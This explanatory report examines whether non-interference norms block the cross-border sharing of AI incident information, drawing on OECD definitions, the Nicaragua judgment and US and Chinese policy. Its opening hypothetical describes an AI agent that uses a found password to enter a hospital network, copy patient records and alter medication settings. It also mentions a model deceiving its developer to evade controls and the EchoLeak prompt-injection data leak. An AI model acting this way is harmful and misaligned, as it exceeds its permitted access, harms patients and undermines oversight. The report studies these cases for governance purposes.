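# Non-interference between states and the sharing of information on AI incidents across borders

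## What an AI incident is and what another country needs to know about it

Non-interference is the diplomatic norm that governments should not criticise or press one another over their domestic matters. It is broader than non-intervention, the rule of international law that forbids one state to coerce another in matters the other may decide freely. Both rest on the idea that some matters belong to one state alone. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes that idea harder to apply, because companies build AI systems in one country and people use them in many others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that harm may occur in a different country from the one where a developer built or trained the system. The harmed country then depends on information held by a foreign company or government. Whether non-interference prevents that information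 from being shared across borders depends first on what the information is.

### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose a company in state A sells an AI agent that keeps its customers' software up to date. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by browsing the web, running code or logging into accounts, whereas a chatbot only replies. One night the agent finds a password in a supplier's files, uses it to enter a hospital's network in state B, copies patient records and changes settings on the server that handles medication orders. By morning the hospital pharmacy is handling orders on paper. The technicians can see a long series of commands from a rented server in a third country, but they cannot tell whether a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or somebody's software is behind them.

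State A is the origin state because the agent's operator is based there, and state B is the affected state. If a firm in a third country had developed the underlying model, B would have to deal with two origin states.

The case is fictional, but its spread across countries is ordinary. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), a non-profit organisation's record of a meeting of 36 experts in London, describes the same pattern, with an incident in one country, a model from another and servers in a third. The participants said that investigators often cannot establish which system was involved, how someone had modified it or where else it is running.

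The agent in the example runs on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents companies build on them. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, uses a British government description of models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The term is relative, so a model can stop counting as frontier AI within a year even if it hasn't changed. This hardly matters to the hospital, since an older model with the right password could do the same damage. It matters more to A, whose government has most reason to guard the models that competitors cannot yet match.

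### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Much of the work on incident reporting builds on definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

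- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The hospital case qualifies as an AI incident on two grounds, because the agent disrupted the pharmacy and copied the records. A wrong dose would be a third ground. Misuse counts as well as malfunction, so the case would still qualify if someone in A had sent the agent there on purpose.

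The same paper defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. This includes near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. If the hospital's login system had turned the agent away, that night's event would have been a near miss, and so a hazard in the OECD's terms. Perset and Aranda also define a serious AI incident as one that causes death, serious harm to health, or something of similar weight. Disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. A pharmacy outage that ends after a day would probably not meet that test, although the paper leaves each jurisdiction free to judge seriousness for itself.

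*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident and finds that they differ mainly in whether harm must have happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts alleged harm and near harm. The European Union's AI Act defines only "serious incidents" and leaves out near misses. California's SB 53, a law for developers of frontier models, also mostly requires harm, but makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition. The failed login at the hospital could therefore enter the AI Incident Database and count as a hazard under the OECD's definition, but it would not be a serious incident under the EU's. Many places have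 not settled the question. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that, at the level of individual sectors, there is no working definition of a serious incident from a general-purpose model.

A mismatch like this can stop a warning even when no one invokes sovereignty. If officials in A don't consider an event an incident under their own law, they have nothing to notify B about, even if B would call it an incident.

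The hospital incident is also an easy case in that it has a date and a place. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes harms that have neither, such as psychological harm from chatbots, which builds up across a large population through exchanges that look minor one by one. With such harms, there is no particular moment at which A could have warned B. Warnings between governments suit sudden events better, and most of what follows concerns those.

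### What responders in the affected state need

In B, the hospital's technicians must act first, then the national cybersecurity team, then perhaps the health ministry. They need answers to six questions, in roughly this order of urgency.

| Question | What B does with the answer | What the answer reveals about AI development in A |
|---|---|---|
| Is an AI system involved? | Prepares for fast action on many machines at once, and looks for an operator to call | Almost nothing |
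| Which system, and who runs it? | Contacts the operator and looks for the same system elsewhere in B | Little: a name and a version, unless the model is still secret |
| Is it still running? | Decides whether to cut the hospital off from outside networks | Almost nothing |
| What did it reach? | Isolates machines, warns patients and other hospitals | Little in a list of accounts and files; much in complete logs |
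| How can B or the operator stop it? | Asks for a shutdown, changes passwords, removes anything the agent left behind | Little if the operator can switch it off; more if B must understand its safeguards |
| Was it deliberate? | Chooses between repair, a criminal inquiry and a diplomatic protest | Often much: the agent's instructions and records of its reasoning |

Intent comes last because it is hard to establish early and others can act without knowing it. Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding whether an incident calls for international coordination, an alert to other countries, or neither. They considered including intent but dropped it, partly because it is "rarely determinable at triage". They also cite the World Health Organization's rules on epidemics, which require a state to report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Similarly, a hospital can change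 its passwords before anyone knows what the operator meant to do.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) set out what an investigator would need to find the cause of an incident, and which parts a company could include in a first report. That report would contain the exact version of the model and system, links to public documentation, a description of the tools the agent could use, and logs with sensitive parts removed. Investigators could request the rest: complete logs, including users' instructions and the model's written reasoning before it acts; records of changes between versions; and documentation of training methods and data. For severe cases, Ezell and colleagues suggest access to the model itself, on the company's premises or through a special interface.

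This second group would reveal information about A's AI development. Training records would help a competitor, and a full account of the safeguards would help anyone who wanted to defeat them. Complete logs may also contain the private data of the company's customers, which would give the company a reason to withhold them even from its own government.

Whether countries can share information about an incident depends on how detailed it is. *Physical AI* (2026) proposes shared formats in which countries describe the system, the event and the safeguards that apply, with controlled access to personal and security-sensitive evidence. A country can use such a format to report that a system has a filter against intrusion, but probably not to explain how the filter works.

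The urgent questions are therefore mostly different from the revealing ones, and under Ortega's proposal for an American reporting system they would also be answered at different times. A company would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would later get access to the model and its documentation to establish the cause. Ezell and colleagues examine a case that followed a similar course. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant give away confidential data. Outside researchers reported the problem and Microsoft repaired it, while the public advisories left out the details that would explain exactly why the assistant complied. The case is only partly comparable to the hospital's, because Microsoft was repairing its own product and had all the records it needed,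 whereas B would be relying on a company abroad to make the repair.

The separation also does not hold in some cases, and in these the developer's secrecy conflicts most directly with the safety of patients. If the agent has left working code on the hospital's machines, B needs much of the logs immediately to find it. If someone has stolen the model, or its developer has published it for anyone to download, the company in A may be unable to shut it down, and B must learn during the incident how the system behaves and what restrains it.

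Existing forms do not quite match the order in which responders need information. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 items for an incident report, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name and version and the organisation behind it are optional, so a report could meet the requirements and still leave B without an answer to its second question. The OECD designed the framework mainly to help policymakers compare incidents and learn from them, which suggests that emergency response needs its own form.

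### Volunteered, requested and required sharing

Information can cross the border in three ways. The company or the government in A can volunteer it to B after noticing the agent's intrusion. B can request it from A after tracing the server and working out who rents it. A binding duty, for example under a treaty, can require A to share it with B. A's own law may also require the company to report to A's government, but that duty alone doesn't ensure that the report reaches B.

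A request works only if B knows there is something to ask about. B knows this after the break-in but may not after a near miss, since a failed login is hard to notice among thousands of others. Gomez and colleagues observe that for most types of incident, developers are almost the only ones who can see a danger before it does harm, and that they have the least incentive to report it. Yet under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, a near miss that exposes a weakness relevant to other systems or countries deserves an alert. B will learn of it only if A volunteers the information or has a duty to pass it on.

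This is in some tension with a common recommendation, favoured by The Future Society, to make reports mandatory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses. There are decent reasons for the split, as participants at the society's meeting warned that compulsory schemes can lead companies to file reports only to comply, and that fear of punishment discourages disclosure. But B must then rely on goodwill to learn of near misses, which are the incidents it is least able to ask about.

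Requests also have a time limit. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the American developer Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Under agreements with some business customers, it stored nothing. A request that spends two months in diplomatic channels could arrive after the company has deleted the logs, even if nobody refused it.

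### The argument from non-interference

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a constraint on national sovereignty among the costs of international coordination on AI. Pushed further, that concern becomes an argument that non-interference and incident response cannot go together:

1. Frontier AI development is an internal affair of the state where it takes place. This is false if governments in practice accept that other states have a say in it, or if serious harm abroad takes the matter out of the purely domestic sphere.
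2. Outsiders may not press a state about its internal affairs. If the prohibition covers only coercion, whose legal threshold is itself in dispute, B remains free to ask questions and even to complain.
3. Incident response needs information about that development. The claim fails wherever responders can contain the harm with facts about the event alone.
4. So non-interference blocks incident response. Even if everything before it is true, this does not follow if the information can reach B without anyone pressing A.

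The hospital case somewhat weakens the third step, because most of what B needs in the first hours concerns one agent on one night, and an operator can supply it without explaining how the model was trained. The step is much stronger for stolen or freely available models and for the later search for causes.

The step to the conclusion also has a gap, because it assumes that B must extract any information that is shared. A is under no pressure when it volunteers a warning, or when the company calls the hospital directly. A treaty duty is harder to classify, because B may well insist that A fulfill it, but A will have agreed to it beforehand.

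A's silence is weak evidence that non-interference prevented it from sharing information. Its government may never have heard about the agent, or may have kept quiet to protect a company, a military programme or an advantage over B. To show that non-interference was the obstacle, one would need to find officials in A who withheld the information because they thought it was none of B's business, or officials in B who did not ask because they thought they had no right to.

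## The legal rule against intervention and the wider norm of non-interference

A government that does not want to answer questions about an AI incident can object that they break international law or that they are improper between sovereign states. Diplomats often use the same words for both objections, but the legal rule of non-intervention covers much less than the norm of non-interference. In the hospital case, nearly everything state B is likely to do in the first days falls outside the legal rule, though some of it may still breach the norm.

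### Where the legal rule comes from

Governments that invoke the rule often cite Article 2(7) of the Charter of the United Nations (UN), which restrains the UN rather than its members in their dealings with each other. It bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through enforcement measures of the Security Council. State A could cite it against a UN body that tried to inspect A's AI companies, but not against state B. The article has given limited protection even against the UN. The General Assembly debated and condemned apartheid for decades, although South Africa protested that its racial laws were its own affair.

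The rule against intervention between states is part of customary international law, which develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, confirmed this in 1986 in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The judges found the rule in the practice of states and in a long series of declarations, and acknowledged that the UN Charter does not spell out such a rule between states.

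The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970), also known as Resolution 2625, rules out any form of coercion, including political and economic coercion, against another state's independence or territory. It also condemns "all other forms of interference" alongside armed intervention, which is one reason why "interference" and "intervention" are hard to distinguish.

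General Assembly resolutions do not bind states by themselves, but the judges used the 1970 resolution as evidence of what states accept as law, partly because of how the United States had responded to it. In 1965, the American representative had called a similar resolution "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". The 1970 resolution repeated the essentials of the earlier one, and the United States made no such reservation.

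The dispute was about an armed campaign in which the United States trained and supplied the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and mined Nicaraguan ports. In paragraph 205 of the judgment, the Court set two conditions for an unlawful intervention. It must concern a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. It must also use coercion, which the Court said "forms the very essence of" prohibited intervention.

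The judges added that they were defining only the aspects of the rule that the case required. The case concerned weapons and mines, so the paragraph is of limited help to lawyers dealing with export controls or a hacked laboratory.

### Domestic jurisdiction

A matter can begin within a state's domestic jurisdiction and later leave it, as the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, explained in 1923. AI development in A may therefore not remain a matter A can decide freely, even though A's companies do the work on A's territory and under A's laws.

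In November 1921, France and the local rulers of Tunisia and Morocco, then French protectorates, issued decrees that imposed French nationality on many people born there if one parent had also been born there. Some were British subjects, and Britain objected. Melbourne Law School's *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)* summarises what followed. Britain relied on treaties with Morocco and Tunisia from 1856 and 1875, which France considered lapsed. France refused arbitration, then argued that the League of Nations could not deal with the dispute either, because the League's Covenant barred its Council from recommending a settlement in a matter "solely within the domestic jurisdiction" of one party.

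The Court agreed with France that nationality was in principle a domestic matter, but found that this dispute was not. The judges wrote that whether a matter belongs to one state alone is "an essentially relative question" that depends on how international relations develop. A state may have made promises to others that limit what it can do in a field it would otherwise control, and a dispute about such a promise is international once another state can invoke it.

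To prevent states from citing just any treaty to bring a neighbour's affairs before the League, the judges required Britain to show legal grounds that, on a provisional view, mattered to the dispute. Britain did not have to show that it would win, and the Court did not decide the merits of its case.

Domestic jurisdiction therefore shrinks as states take on obligations. If A signs a treaty that requires it to report serious AI incidents to the other parties, whether to report such an incident to them is no longer a purely domestic choice. A would remain free to decide matters the treaty doesn't cover, such as how much it spends on computing power or which models it allows. It would also keep its freedom towards states outside the treaty, because under the 1923 opinion an obligation limits a state's discretion only towards those who can invoke it.

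The judges noted that domestic matters may "very closely concern the interests of more than one State", so the damage to B's hospital does not by itself take A's AI policy out of A's domestic jurisdiction. B must point to an obligation, though it need not come from a treaty. Among the commentators Melbourne Law School cites, Robert Sloane reads the opinion as implying that custom and general principles can also limit a state's discretion. Laura van Waas observes that the law on nationality has changed a great deal since 1923, when standards against discrimination and statelessness hardly existed. The law on AI could conceivably develop in a similar way, but the change in nationality law took decades.

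The effect of a promise also depends on whether it is legally binding and to whom it is made. In the Nicaragua case, the United States complained that the Nicaraguan government had broken a commitment to hold free elections. The International Court of Justice saw nothing to prevent a state from binding itself even on such a central domestic question, but it found that Nicaragua had made only a political pledge. Nicaragua had also made the pledge to the Organization of American States, so even if it had been legally binding, the United States could not have insisted on compliance by itself. By the same reasoning, a declaration at an AI summit would not change A's domestic jurisdiction. If A made a binding promise to report incidents to an international body, B might have to pursue the matter through that body.

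### Coercion

Under the Nicaragua judgment, the United States clearly breached the rule against intervention by giving the contras money, training, weapons and intelligence, because it meant to coerce Nicaragua's government in matters that government could decide freely. It made no difference whether the United States shared the contras' aim of overthrowing the government. Purely humanitarian aid, by contrast, would have been lawful if the United States had given it to everyone in need and not only to the contras and their dependents.

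The United States had also stopped economic aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that these measures together amounted to a systematic violation of the rule. The Court said in a single sentence, without giving reasons, that it could not regard economic action of this kind as a breach of non-intervention. It also found that the embargo broke a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries, which shows that pressure can be unlawful without being an intervention.

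The judgment is compatible with at least two accounts of coercion. On the narrower account, one state coerces another when it tries to force it into a particular decision by threatening to harm it. On the broader account, a state also coerces another by taking control of the matter away from it, even secretly and without any demand. Suella Braverman, then Attorney General for England and Wales, defended the broader view in a 2022 speech, arguing that coercion may consist in depriving a state of its "freedom of control" over its own matters. She gave the disruption of essential medical services as an example.

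The difference would matter for the hospital in B if A's own government had sent the agent. A secret attack made without any demand is hard to call coercion on the narrower account, but it could well be an unlawful intervention on Braverman's. In this case, however, a company in A runs the agent for commercial reasons. The rule binds states, so the agent's break-in is not an intervention by A unless A directed it or is responsible for it on some other ground.

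Some lawyers judge economic pressure mainly by its purpose, and would treat a modest sanction as coercive if it aims to dictate a sovereign decision. Others ask whether the target still has a real choice, which depends on how badly it needs what the other state withholds. Neither approach establishes how much pressure is too much, and states have little incentive to settle the matter because most of the powerful ones both use economic pressure and object to it.

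### The wider norm

The diplomatic norm does without coercion altogether. China and India gave it a well-known form in 1954, in an agreement on trade with Tibet whose preamble lists what they later called the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence:

- mutual respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty
- mutual non-aggression
- mutual non-interference in each other's internal affairs
- equality and mutual benefit
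- peaceful coexistence

China still presents the principles as a foundation of its foreign policy, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations has its own version of the norm. The 1954 agreement does not define interference, so a government can apply the norm to an invasion or to a critical remark, and nobody can say with much confidence when a state has broken it.

The most detailed attempt to write the norm down is Resolution 36/103, the Declaration on the Inadmissibility of Intervention and Interference in the Internal Affairs of States, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1981. Under the declaration, no state may intervene or interfere "in any form or for any reason whatsoever". It lists many duties, several of which would be relevant to a dispute over AI. States should abstain from defamatory campaigns and hostile propaganda used to interfere in another state's affairs.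 They should not use trade or technical measures to stop another state from freely determining its development, or use human rights issues to exert pressure. They should refrain from economic, political or military activity on another state's territory without its consent.

The Assembly adopted the declaration by 120 votes to 22, with 6 abstentions, and most of the opposition came from Western states. Its legal weight is disputed mainly because of this vote. A large majority is some evidence of what states consider lawful, but custom also requires matching practice, and a sizeable group of economically powerful states had rejected the text. The International Court of Justice did not list Resolution 36/103 among the texts it relied on in 1986. That omission is only limited evidence against the declaration, because the judges were looking for declarations that the United States had accepted,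 and it had voted against this one. Still, it is safer to treat the declaration as a statement of what many governments wanted than as a code of law.

Resolution 36/103 also contains duties that an affected state could cite against a government that relies on the resolution to fend off questions. Every state must ensure that nobody uses its territory in a way that violates another state's sovereignty or disrupts its political, economic and social stability. States also have a "right and duty" to take an active part in solving outstanding international issues. B could quote these passages to A after the attack on the hospital.

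### From a question to sabotage

The difference between the rule and the norm is easiest to see in specific acts. In the six below, B wants information about an AI system in A or wants to stop A's AI project.

| What B does | Legal rule of non-intervention | Wider norm of non-interference |
|---|---|---|
| Asks A for data on an incident | Not engaged | Engaged only on a broad reading, mainly if B asks about A's laboratories or policy |
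| Accuses A in public | Not engaged | Engaged for governments that treat criticism as interference |
| Makes access to its market depend on disclosure by the supplier | Normally not engaged | Arguably engaged |
| Threatens to cut chip exports unless A discloses | Disputed | Engaged |
| Breaks into a laboratory in A to copy data | Normally not engaged, but B may violate A's sovereignty | Engaged |
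| Sabotages an AI project in A | Engaged on the broader account of coercion; disputed for secret sabotage on the narrower one | Engaged |

If state B asks state A for incident data, A remains free to refuse, so the request is not coercive. Whether it respects the wider norm of non-interference depends on what B asks for. It would be odd for A to call an event in a hospital in B an internal affair of A. Questions about the AI system's training or safeguards are more delicate.

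A may also see the company as closer to the state than B does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers viewed AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The military researchers repeatedly linked DeepMind's abilities to the power of the American state. A government that thinks this way about foreign companies may expect others to think the same about its own, and may take a technical question about a model as a question about national strength.

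The way B collects the answer can be unlawful. If B's investigators travelled to A and questioned the company's engineers without A's permission, they would be exercising B's public authority on A's territory. That would very likely violate A's sovereignty, even if the questioning was polite.

**A public accusation.** Suppose B's health minister tells the press that A lets reckless companies endanger foreign patients. This would embarrass A, but A can still decide how to regulate its companies, and embarrassment alone is not coercion under either account. Under Resolution 36/103, A has an argument from the wider norm only if the minister's statement is part of a defamatory campaign or hostile propaganda that serves to interfere. An accurate account of what happened in B's own hospital hardly fits that description.

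Governments that read the norm broadly would object anyway, while others regard criticism as an ordinary part of diplomacy. Whether the accusation is well founded still matters, because a UN group of governmental experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate accusations that another state is behind a wrongful cyber operation. B's minister would therefore be wise to distinguish the company's agent from the government of A.

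**Market access.** B could allow AI products from A on its market only if the supplier agrees to report incidents to B's authorities. The European Union's AI Act takes roughly this approach to the most capable general-purpose models. Providers that offer these models in the EU must report serious incidents, wherever they are based.

B's rules for its own market are within B's domestic jurisdiction, and the company can decline to sell there. A's government can still make all its own decisions. The embargo in the Nicaragua case was not a breach of the legal rule, so a condition on sales is very unlikely to be one, although trade agreements may restrict it. A could still complain under the wider norm that B is in effect regulating companies in A. That complaint becomes stronger the more B's condition reaches beyond the products sold in B, for instance by requiring the company to disclose what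 its unreleased models did in tests in A. It would be stronger still if B demanded that A change its secrecy laws before any company from A could sell to B.

Suppose state B controls the supply of advanced chips that state A's data centres need, and tells A's government that it will stop exports unless A hands over the full records of the incident. The wider norm clearly covers this threat, because Resolution 36/103 expressly mentions this kind of economic pressure. Lawyers disagree about whether the legal rule also covers it.

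B can argue that no general rule obliges a state to trade, and that the Court accepted an embargo in 1986. A can reply that the judges ruled only on the measures before them, and that B is making trade conditional on a decision that is A's to make as a sovereign state. A can also cite the Friendly Relations Declaration, which condemns economic measures to coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights. A's argument is stronger if it has no other supplier. In the 1986 case, sugar was important to Nicaragua, but Nicaragua could have sold it to buyers outside the United States.

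Western governments have recently moved closer to A's position when they are the target of economic pressure. In 2023 the European Union adopted an Anti-Coercion Instrument against countries that threaten trade or investment measures to obtain a particular decision from the EU or a member state. It describes such pressure as interference in "legitimate sovereign choices". A threat to withhold chips unless a member state discloses its AI records would fit that definition quite well. As EU law, the instrument cannot settle what international law prohibits, but it makes it harder for European governments to insist that economic pressure is never coercive.

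The outcome may depend less on coercion than on A's existing obligations. If a treaty required A to give B the records, A would no longer be free to decide whether to disclose them, and the threat would not be a prohibited intervention, although B's own trade obligations would still apply. If A had broken a duty it owed to B, B could also take proportionate countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. The judges in 1986 reserved countermeasures for the injured state, so it is doubtful whether an ally of B that makes the chips could take them on B's behalf.

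**Intrusion into a laboratory.** B's intelligence service might copy the records from the developer's network instead of asking for them. Secret copying does not normally force A to decide anything, so most lawyers would not call it an intervention. It may still violate A's territorial sovereignty, which the International Court of Justice treated in 1986 as a related but separate principle. The Court found that unauthorised flights over Nicaragua directly infringed the country's sovereignty, without asking whether they had coerced anyone. The same principle would apply if B's agents physically broke into the laboratory.

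Governments disagree about whether the principle of sovereignty also prohibits remote intrusions into computers in another state. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General for England and Wales, said that current international law contains no specific rule against cyber activity beyond the prohibition of intervention. The French armed forces ministry took nearly the opposite view in 2019, when it said that a cyberattack by another state on French digital systems is a breach of sovereignty. The African Union argued in 2024 that unauthorised access to computers in another state is unlawful in itself. The French government could therefore treat a remote break-in at a laboratory in France as a violation of sovereignty, while the British government could regard the same act against a laboratory in Britain as merely unfriendly.

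B's need for evidence would not excuse the intrusion. In 1986 the Court repeated a passage from its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, in which it had rejected a right to intervene on another state's territory to secure evidence, partly because only powerful states would be able to use it. The wider norm of non-interference applies here too, but it has done little to stop spying. Nearly every government that can spy does so, and nearly every government objects when it discovers foreign spies at home.

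*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with methods ranging from cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and compares it to nuclear deterrence. The likelihood of such attacks is uncertain. Patell and Guest note that analysts differ widely on the risk of preventive conflict, with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end.

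A strike on a data centre would be a use of force and would violate the legal rule, the wider norm and A's sovereignty. Whether a cyberattack that quietly ruins a training run counts as intervention depends on the account of coercion. On the broader account it does, because B has taken away A's control over whether to build the model. The narrower account requires B to want a particular decision from A, and a saboteur who hopes that A will blame a software bug makes no demand. An open threat to sabotage the project unless A stops would be coercive on either account. Deterrence requires open threats, so the strategy in the 2025 paper may be easier to condemn as intervention when B announces it than when B keeps it secret.

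B might argue that A's AI project threatens B's survival. To address such fears, Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its rivals, for instance by publicly vowing to use powerful AI only in ways that do not undermine their sovereignty. But the fear does not give B a legal right to attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice noted that American officials had sometimes justified interventions by citing a country's ideology or level of armaments, but the court treated these as statements of policy, not law. It also held that collective self-defence requires an armed attack, and that even supplying weapons to rebels in a neighbouring country does not amount to one. States disagree on how early they may act against an imminent attack, but a training run seems far removed from any attack.

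A government that fears sabotage of its data centres has reason to be suspicious of even the most harmless act in the table, a request from a rival to know which safeguards failed and where a system was running.

### What B may ask

The second step in the argument from non-interference, that outsiders may not press a state about its internal affairs, is too broad as a statement of law. B may ask, complain and regulate its own market. It breaks the rule only if its pressure deprives A of a free choice in a matter that is still A's to decide. Volunteering a warning or making a plain request falls well short of that. Nor does B break the rule by insisting on a report that a treaty requires, because the matter is then no longer A's alone to decide.

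The claim is closer to the truth as a description of diplomacy. Some governments would resent a request, especially if B made it publicly or asked about the laboratory when it needed to know about the hospital. B can reduce this risk by having its technical experts contact their counterparts in A privately and ask only about the incident. Even then, the freedom that makes the request lawful also allows A to refuse or ignore it if A has no duty to answer, and doing so would not break the rule against intervention.

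## Whether governments treat frontier AI development as an internal affair

The argument from non-interference starts from the claim that frontier AI development is an internal affair of the state where it takes place. Governments rarely put it that way. They appeal instead to sovereignty, self-determination or an equal right to develop technology when they object to things as different as a UN regulator, a ban on chip exports and an EU fine. "Internal affair" can refer to at least three claims, and a government may hold one without the others.

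| Claim | What A would tell B after the attack on the hospital | Conduct by A that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation: a state alone regulates its developers | B may not set conditions for a company in A | A sets conditions for foreign developers |
| Progress: no outsider may restrict a state's progress in AI | B may not hold up chips or demand a pause in training | A holds back AI development elsewhere |
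| Information: a state owes outsiders no information about its AI development | B has no claim to know which safeguards failed | A demands such information from others, or accepts a duty to provide it |

Only the information claim would directly prevent B from being warned. A's government could insist that nobody else may regulate its companies or slow them down and still call B's health ministry on the night of the attack.

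### The United States

The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as telling a UN Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting, he added that the way to a better future lay partly in the cooperation of statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations". He objected to an authority above states, and he did not object to one government asking another for information.

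In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told governments in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local" and warned them against international efforts that would sacrifice "national self-determination". He recommended that they build their own AI on American components, with "sovereign policies within your borders, under your control". The speech was partly a sales pitch, since it also announced new financing for buyers of American technology. But if every country controls AI policy within its borders, then another country may set rules for an American agent that operates in its hospitals. Kratsios's principle therefore supports that country's right to regulate at least as much as it supports the United States' right.

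President Trump came closer to the progress claim in November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence, and would not allow it. In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) adds that he has repeatedly warned that wide-reaching international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. This is an argument about rivalry, which a government can make without believing that other states have no right to comment on its AI development.

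The United States does not extend the progress claim to China. In October 2022 it began to restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it pressed Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar limits. The Trump administration later allowed some chip sales to China. In New Delhi, Kratsios pointed to the administration's repeal of an earlier framework that had placed partners such as India in what he called a "supposed second tier". The looser controls on China are still meant to slow its AI development.

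American officials could reply that a country decides what it sells, and that declining to sell is not interference. This is a fairly good legal answer, but if withholding chips leaves China's sovereignty intact, then the progress claim protects a state only against foreign regulators, not against a rival that controls something it needs.

Washington's position on sharing information is less uniform. Axios (2025) concluded from the UN debates that the United States might stay outside any global agreement on handling AI disasters. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of a UN scientific panel on AI, which can only summarise research. Yet in September 2026 it proposed to China that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system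 for AI safety*. These positions are compatible if the United States is willing to exchange information with governments it chooses but does not want to be obliged to share it with a world body.

American agencies also take an open interest in how other countries build their models. In 2025, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which covered how easily users could get round their safeguards. The centre needed no help from Beijing because anyone could download the models. In September 2026, The Straits Times reports, three agencies accused six Chinese firms of stealing the output of American models to train their own, a practice known as distillation, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China called the accusation groundless. A government that makes such accusations can hardly claim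 that a developer's methods concern only the developer's home state, although American officials would say that theft from American companies had already made the matter their concern.

### China

Non-interference is a stated foundation of Chinese foreign policy. The main Chinese text on non-interference and AI, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), applies the principle to the sale and use of AI across borders rather than to AI developers. Under the initiative, suppliers should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and "strictly abide by their laws". The initiative also opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in "other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order".

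Both passages concern what a foreign AI system does inside a country, and neither says that building AI is an internal affair of the builder's state. If anything, they help an affected state. B could quote them to A after the attack, because an agent from A entered a hospital in B and broke B's laws. The passages also commit Chinese developers, at least on paper, to following European rules when selling in Europe.

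China's law takes the same approach. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and let the authorities have foreign services blocked if they do not comply. China therefore does not accept that an American company answers only to American regulators, and Beijing would find it awkward to complain when other governments treat Chinese companies the same way.

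ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* noted that the 2023 initiative made national sovereignty a separate principle, and predicted that sovereignty and non-interference would become a core part of China's AI diplomacy. Later documents partly support this prediction. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles and calls for digital governance that allows for differences in development. But like the initiative, it does not use sovereignty to rule out questions about laboratories.

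China objects most strongly when other states hold back its developers. In its 2023 initiative, it asserted that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size or social system, and opposed both exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. At the Security Council in 2025, Vice Minister Ma Zhaoxu criticised governments that cut supply chains, stretch the concept of national security and put up technological barriers, according to the United Nations transcript. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a group of mostly Asian states that includes China and Russia, endorsed the equal right to develop AI in a September 2025 declaration, excerpted in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. A year later, The Straits Times still described Beijing as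 taking AI safety seriously while objecting to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up.

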